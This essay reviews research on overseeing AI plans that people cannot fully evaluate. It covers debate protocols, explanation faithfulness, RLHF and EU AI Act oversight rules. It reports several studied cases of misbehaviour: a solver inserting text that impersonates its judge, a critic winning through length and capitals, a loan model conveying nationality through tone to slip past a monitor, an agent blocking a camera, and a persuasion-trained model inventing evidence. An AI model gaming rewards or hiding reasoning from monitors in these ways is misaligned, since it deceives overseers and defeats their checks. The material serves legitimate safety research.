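A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics, each with around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of the smallest claims to reach the right verdict on them, which is hard.

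The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' power is limited, the judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check completely, or that still hold despite a few errors. This limits her to judging little beyond the problems in NP.

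### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem by no longer requiring the opponent to find the error. One system, the *prover*, argues for an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
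2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others. These imply a new probability for the claim above them. If this differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
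4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
5. When a claim is small enough, the human judge decides whether it is true, and the prover's last reward depends on how far the estimator was from her verdict.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the main claim no chance. These numbers are consistent because the estimator assigns no chance to all ten being true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim where the estimator is wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator will be off by about 0.01, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

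The estimator could abuse this freedom by spreading small doubts over a good argument, so the researchers need honest arguments to be *stable*. Roughly, an argument has stability *ρ* if a doubt of *ε* about each subclaim can change the conclusion with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. Their example is a review of 300 drug trials, 200 of which find that a drug works. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 percent, so *ρ* is 4.

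If a proof needs all 1,000 of its steps, an estimator can give each step a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong and still consistently give the conclusion no chance of being true, as long as it assumes that exactly one step is wrong, without identifying which. A prover who knows that the proof is correct can gain only 0.001 by showing that the estimate for any one step is wrong.

If an argument isn't stable, the scheme remains safe because a dishonest prover still can't expect to win. But an honest prover may lose, and the overseer would then turn down a good plan. This could easily happen with a schedule in which one late delivery delays everything after it. Adding a few spare days between steps would make the argument for the schedule more stable. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest asking for machine-checked proofs and keeping the debate for less exact claims.

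Three researchers who joined the paper later found and corrected an error in how the first version defined stability. The theorem holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get some wrong. It shows that a good strategy exists for the estimator, but the procedure that constructs this strategy uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Ordinary training would have to find such a strategy some other way.

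Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a small test in which this method did not work. They trained a prover and an estimator from a language model with about a billion parameters, using questions about passages of several thousand words. The systems learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, and they don't think the model's size explains everything. But size is hard to rule out as the full explanation, because the model was so small and sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training.

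### People as judges

Two recent experiments tested simpler debates on people. Both compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, on topics most of them had heard little about, such as mirror life. Each person saw one exchange, with turns of at most 100 words.

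| Share of correct judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A persuasive consultant can mislead judges when nobody argues the other side. In the COVID-19 experiment, when the consultant argued against judges who had been right, only 49 percent of their judgments stayed right. Debate protected judges better, although for the sceptical group its advantage over consultancy could have been due to chance.

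The improvement in the second experiment is less impressive than it looks. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with the correct general view of the topic and half with a mistaken one, and the consultancy group began close to 50 percent. The debate group began well below that, so part of its gain may have made up for a poor start, and it finished only slightly above chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

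These debates were short, and the judges could understand the claims. The debates are evidence that hearing an opponent helps misinformed people, but they don't test what happens when a capable debater hides an error in a thousand-step argument.

### Weaker models as judges

People can't judge every answer an AI system gives during training, so developers often use another model to judge them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised the accuracy of one such judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop could be due to chance.

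Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give a possible reason for such mixed results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They had a strong model solve problems in programming, logic and mathematics, and had an equally strong critic, which was free to agree, comment on the solution. The critic's comments raised a Gemini judge's accuracy on logic puzzles by 10.8 percentage points compared with letting the first model explain itself, but made no clear difference to the weakest judges.

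Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge was capable enough to engage with the criticism. Even then, the judge often followed the critic. For one pair of models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Further rounds of rebuttal added little. Such a judge gives deferential approval to the critic, even though it can see the whole argument.

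Judging is harder when the system being judged is trained to win the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy rose to 72.6 percent and then fell, while its rewards kept rising.

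The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for the share of verdicts the solver lost. Accuracy rose to 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The more useful result is probably that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

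However, this worked only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. With no limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. It also used bold type and capital letters to declare that solutions had catastrophic flaws. A word limit stops some of this, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design and audit the rules of such debates instead of judging each answer. An overseer in that role would approve a training procedure, and would need evidence that it works on problems whose answers she can't check.

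### Training a system to be easy to check

A developer can also reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Researchers call this a *prover-verifier game*. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on primary-school mathematics problems in 2024. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow.

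The researchers then trained a small model to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model was rewarded for writing solutions that the small model accepted, with correct solutions required in its role as a "helpful" prover and wrong ones in its role as a "sneaky" prover. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, each time training the small model on the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

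The helpful prover became more accurate, and the small model became harder to fool. Although the training used no human judges, people with little time to check the solutions also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So the method can make an honest system easier to check, but it also produces a system that is better at misleading people, so a developer has to be sure which one she is using.

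The small model also had to learn from problems with known answers, which are easy to get for school mathematics. For hospital schedules, the developer might have to wait for earlier projects to finish and hope that the next one resembles them.

### What the judge still has to understand

All these methods require the judge to understand the question and to judge the final small step correctly. In the 40-turn game, she has to know what winning means and be able to see who won. Debate can't help her with a fact that nobody can show her. As Irving and colleagues point out, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

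The judge doesn't always need to understand the intermediate steps. A novice can watch AlphaZero retreat its queen without knowing why, and still see it give checkmate 30 moves later. Irving and his co-authors give a similar example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. A judge hears that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. If both debaters accept all this, she can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is.

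This works because the conclusion follows from the form of the sentences. It stops working when the debaters disagree about whether a concept applies to something in the world. Suppose the planning system has learned from millions of airflow simulations that hospital rooms differ in a property it labels W, and that rooms with W have fewer infections. It recommends a ventilation design because every room would then have W, but a critic disputes that the rooms would have it.

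If the debaters can say which half of an argument is wrong, they can reduce 4,000 steps to one in twelve halvings, so length alone would not be a serious obstacle here. But halving a claim about W only produces smaller claims about W. The debaters can narrow the dispute from the building to the east wing, then to room 12, and finally to the corner beside bed 3, and the overseer will be no better able to tell whether that corner has W than whether the building does.

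The system could try to define W in terms she knows, such as temperatures and air speeds. If the definition is short, she learns the concept and the debate can continue. But the definition may be extremely long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in an AI system's own terms can be too long for the system to write out in terms a person can judge. An error in such a long translation could be as hard to find as the false claim among the 1,024.

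The system may also have no argument to translate. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts often trust their concepts because of long experience rather than because they can derive them from simpler principles. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will be messy and another clean, and usually be right, without being able to prove it to a lay judge. The system might know about W in the same way.

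The overseer's best hope is to find a consequence of W that she can observe. If the system predicts that smoke released beside bed 3 will leave through the ceiling vent, and the critic predicts that it will drift towards bed 4, she can release some smoke and watch. This tests their predictions about the air in that corner, but she must still rely on the system's claim that moving the air this way prevents infections.

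## What explanation and human approval can establish

When the smoke has cleared, the overseer still has to accept or reject the ventilation design. If she signs, her colleagues will probably take her signature as a reason to think the design is good. People rarely spell out the argument behind such a sign-off, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The system disclosed the option to her in full.
2. Someone who has seen an option in full can evaluate it.
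3. She approved it.
4. So the option serves her ends by her own lights.

The second premise is true of the supplier two towns away, because the overseer only had to read a price list. It is false of the 11th-century householder looking at a drawing of an air conditioner, though a lesson or a trial could make it true. It is also false of the 4,000-step schedule and of a design whose value depends on W, and for these there may be no explanation short enough to help. If the overseer approves either of them, her approval is deferential and the conclusion doesn't follow.

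A hospital could test the second premise by mixing faulty plans in with good ones and seeing which she approves. Suppose half the plans she reviews are good, and she approves 90 percent of those. If she also approves 90 percent of the faulty ones, a plan she approves is still only 50 percent likely to be good. If she approves 30 percent of the faulty ones, that likelihood rises to 75 percent. The share of faulty plans she approves is her *false positive rate*, and an explanation meant to help her evaluate plans should lower it.

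### Explanations that don't match the system's reasons

An AI system's explanation can be an argument that an option is good, or a report of how the system arrived at it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it did so. It described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Inside the network, the researchers found one pathway that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit.

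The explanation was easy to understand but *unfaithful*, meaning it didn't describe how the model got its answer. This does no harm here, because the school method soundly shows that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it. An overseer who can follow the whole argument for a plan doesn't need to know how the system produced it. Faithfulness matters when she can't follow the argument and has to decide whether to trust the system's judgment.

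In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemini model to assess made-up loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision and cash flow matched it 70 percent of the time.

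After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it described her as English, the model wrote that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. A loan officer could have found either summary reasonable.

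The researchers exposed the trick by changing the nationality on each application and nothing else. The model's performance fell sharply, so nationality must have been affecting its decisions. An overseer could run this kind of test without following the system's reasoning, but she could only test for influences she had already thought of.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

People often trust an answer more when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the answer is right. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendations, including the wrong ones. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations increased reliance on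 both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or whose explanations contained contradictions.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a better result in 2023, using mazes. An AI system recommended an exit to people, and some also saw its route drawn on the maze. In hard mazes, seeing the route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking a route takes much less effort than finding one. In easy mazes, seeing the route made little difference.

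These results fit together if explanations help mainly by making mistakes easier to find. A source or a drawn route gives people something to check, whereas a paragraph of plausible reasons may only make the answer sound better. By this standard, "steps 212 and 3,090 both need the crane on Tuesday" would help the hospital overseer, but "the schedule carefully balances cost and disruption" would not. However, people in these experiments could have worked out most of the answers themselves with enough time, so the experiments are weaker evidence about plans that nobody could evaluate unaided.

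### Training a system to win approval

Explanations become less trustworthy if the developer has trained the system to win approval. Many chatbots learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers the reward model rates highly. Although the developer wants correct answers, this process rewards answers that look correct, whether or not they are.

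Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more misleading. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired people to judge the results, allowing three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
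|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate. In the second set-up, the judges' false positive rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained models picked out favourable evidence or invented it, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

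*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with this experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received the question and the argument but never the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still earn rewards for arguments that sounded right.

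When Chandna and colleagues reran the first set-up with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result must have depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they still think that optimising for human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead.

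The corrected experiment is the better guide to ordinary chatbot training, where a competent developer would give the reward model the information it needs. The flawed experiment is closer to the hospital overseer's position, because its reward model never sees the passage and so can't reward true answers over convincing ones. The overseer similarly can't evaluate the plans she approves. If a developer trained the planning system on her approval, a schedule worth −20 would earn as much reward as an equally convincing one worth 10.

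Later studies also found that training for approval or persuasion can make models more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a test about selling products, it also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded a model almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. The model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and another AI model played the juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so inventions were easy to spot. With jurors who initially gave conviction a probability of 0.1, training increased the average shift in their belief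 from 0.49 to 0.86. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The trained model also became worse at recognising invented claims when the researchers asked it whether they were true, so asking a system whether its explanation is accurate may not help much. Honest methods such as logical argument were persuasive too. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable methods, some honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. But a penalty for inventing evidence only works if someone can recognise the invention, which is fairly easy with a fixed list of evidence and much harder when the system says a room has W. The juror was also a machine, and people might react differently.

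### What European law counts as an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on whether a company can explain an automated decision by handing over its algorithm. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. An Austrian court noticed that this score was inconsistent with the refusal.

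An expert advising that court thought CK should receive the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other scores from the same period to check them against. The Court of Justice held instead that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used, however complicated the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

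By this reasoning, all 4,000 lines of the schedule would be a disclosure but not an explanation. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, and "equal weight" may not have been. CK may not be able to confirm that the explanation is faithful herself. But if the company says the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see and could compare the explanation with the formula.

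The right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions. If the company tells CK that she would have passed with an income €200 a month higher, she can point out any error in the income it recorded. But she still won't know whether the scoring method is any good.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

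Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require them to be able to tell whether each output is right. An overseer could therefore meet its requirements and still approve a plan in deference to the system's known accuracy.

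The article has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. This is reasonable because people can compare two photographs. A second signature on the schedule would add very little if neither signer could evaluate it.

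*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't do enough about design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. An overseer with 200 plans to approve in a day will probably approve too many, however well she understands the bias. Planting faulty plans among the 200 would test more directly whether her oversight is effective.

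Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

### What an overseer can do without evaluating a plan

An overseer who can't evaluate a plan can still refuse it, but she may refuse good plans and accept bad ones. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show how costly this can be. In their example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

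| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They would average 1.75 if the assistant ran code for version 1.0 without asking and waited only with code for version 2.0. If it could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the matching pairs, and the average would rise to 2. If she couldn't understand the message, the average would be 1 again.

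In this game, the overseer's payoff is 0.75 lower if she insists on approval than if she lets the assistant sometimes act alone. The calculation assumes that the assistant shares her goals exactly. If she isn't sure of that, keeping her veto may be well worth the lower payoff.

She can also insist on being able to turn back. Suppose the first month of the schedule would show whether it was going wrong, and switching to plan B then would leave her with 5 instead of 7. If *p* is the chance that the schedule is worth 10, its expected value is now 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is more than 7 when *p* is above 0.4, compared with the 0.9 she needed without the option of turning back.

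An operator's veto works only if she can recognise trouble in time. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, call an operator's knowledge *adequate* if she can always tell when a system is behaving badly, even if she doesn't know everything it might do. They apply the idea to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In some of these accidents the screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator could press a key to carry on. Operators could have stopped the treatment, but they couldn't tell from the warning that the patient was in danger.

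Signing the plan also makes the overseer responsible for it, which gives her a reason to be careful. But care may not improve her decision if she can't evaluate the plan. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. It would be fairer to hold the overseer responsible for things she can do, such as arranging independent checks and stopping work when a ward becomes unsafe.

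### Reasonable dependence on experts

Deferential approval can be perfectly rational. The philosopher John Hardwig defended a general version of this claim in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. His argument is roughly as follows:

- An expert can have good reasons to believe something that a layperson couldn't understand even if she heard them.
- The layperson can have good reasons to believe that the expert has such reasons.
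- She then has good reasons to believe it too, although she doesn't have the expert's evidence.

Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If each had refused to believe anything they hadn't personally checked, nobody would have known the result. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

The argument is convincing, but it depends heavily on the second step. Hardwig later emphasised that the layperson relies on the expert's honesty as well as competence. Scientists can learn about one another from colleagues and from attempts to repeat their experiments. The hospital overseer may have nothing comparable for a new planning system, and the studies of explanations suggest she shouldn't be reassured just because it explains itself well.

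A track record is often better evidence. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that people who know no astronomy can still check a predicted eclipse by looking up on the right day. Similarly, the overseer could check whether the system's earlier schedules finished on time. By Laplace's rule, nine successes and no failures would give the next schedule a 10 in 11 chance of finishing on time, just over the 90 percent she needs. This record would be weak evidence, because a system that fails one time in ten would succeed nine times in a row about 39 percent of the time.

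For a track record to be good evidence, the next project also has to resemble the earlier ones. Nine good schedules for repainting corridors are little evidence that a system can plan the closure of two wards at once. A system with aims of its own could do well on small projects to win approval for a large one. When a design's results take decades to appear, the overseer can't wait for a track record.

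### Accepting only plans the overseer can foresee to be good

A developer could instead train the system to propose only plans whose benefits an overseer can foresee. This is the idea behind *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which Farquhar and colleagues developed for future systems whose strategies people might not understand well enough to judge.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries to maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … , where each *r* is the reward after one step. It can therefore learn to do something odd at step 1 because it leads to reward at step 40, even if nobody understands the connection. Under MONA, the system tries to maximise only *r*₁ + *a*₁ at step 1, where *a*₁ is the overseer's estimate, made before she sees any results, of how useful that step will be later. Benefits she can't foresee add nothing to *a*₁.

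The researchers compared the two methods in three settings:

- A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests followed by poor programs. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't seen.
- In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA didn't use nationality. Its decisions were about as good as they could be without it, but not as good as those of the model that cheated.
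- In a simple simulated world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw one go in. An agent trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In these experiments, the reward lost by using MONA was mostly reward that the designers didn't want the system to earn. The loss is greater when a plan is good but nobody can foresee that it is. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and top players at first thought it was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained with MONA to learn. The three experiments didn't measure this loss, because none of them included a good plan whose value people couldn't foresee.

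If the hospital overseer keeps to plans she can judge, she ends up with B, which is worth 7. That is 3 less than the opaque schedule if the schedule is really worth 10, and 27 more if it is worth −20.

The overseer's estimates must not depend on actual outcomes. When the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the task, the system went back to conveying nationality through its tone. So MONA can't reward steps based on the trial they led to, such as an hour beside a working air conditioner. The overseer could ask a team of specialists to make the estimates, which would let the system learn more sophisticated plans. She would then depend on the specialists in the way Hardwig describes.

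MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A system that explains each step before the overseer rates it can still earn approval with a persuasive but false explanation. The researchers recommend steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to need it.

### Which remedy helps in which case

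How much the overseer's approval can establish depends on what she was missing and on which remedies she has used.

| Case | Disclosure | Explanation | Machine checking | Debate or a rival adviser | What her approval can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier she never thought of | Enough | The price list is enough | Not needed | A rival may name the supplier if the first adviser won't | Informed |
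| An air conditioner, for someone who doesn't know the physics | Not enough | Works if there is time to teach him, or to run a trial | Can't show that the physical laws are true | Can test the reasons he hears | Informed after the lesson or trial |
| A schedule of 4,000 steps | Not enough | Helps if it points to something she can check | Can show that the schedule meets stated requirements | Helps if a critic can find the flaws | Informed about the stated requirements, deferential about the rest |
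| A proof of 17 million lines | Not enough | May take months or years | Enough, if the formal statement is right | Rarely needed | Informed about the statement, deferential about the proof |
| A ventilation design that depends on W | Not enough | May be too long to give | Can't show that W prevents infections | Helps only where W has effects she can observe | Deferential, and safer if she can reverse it |
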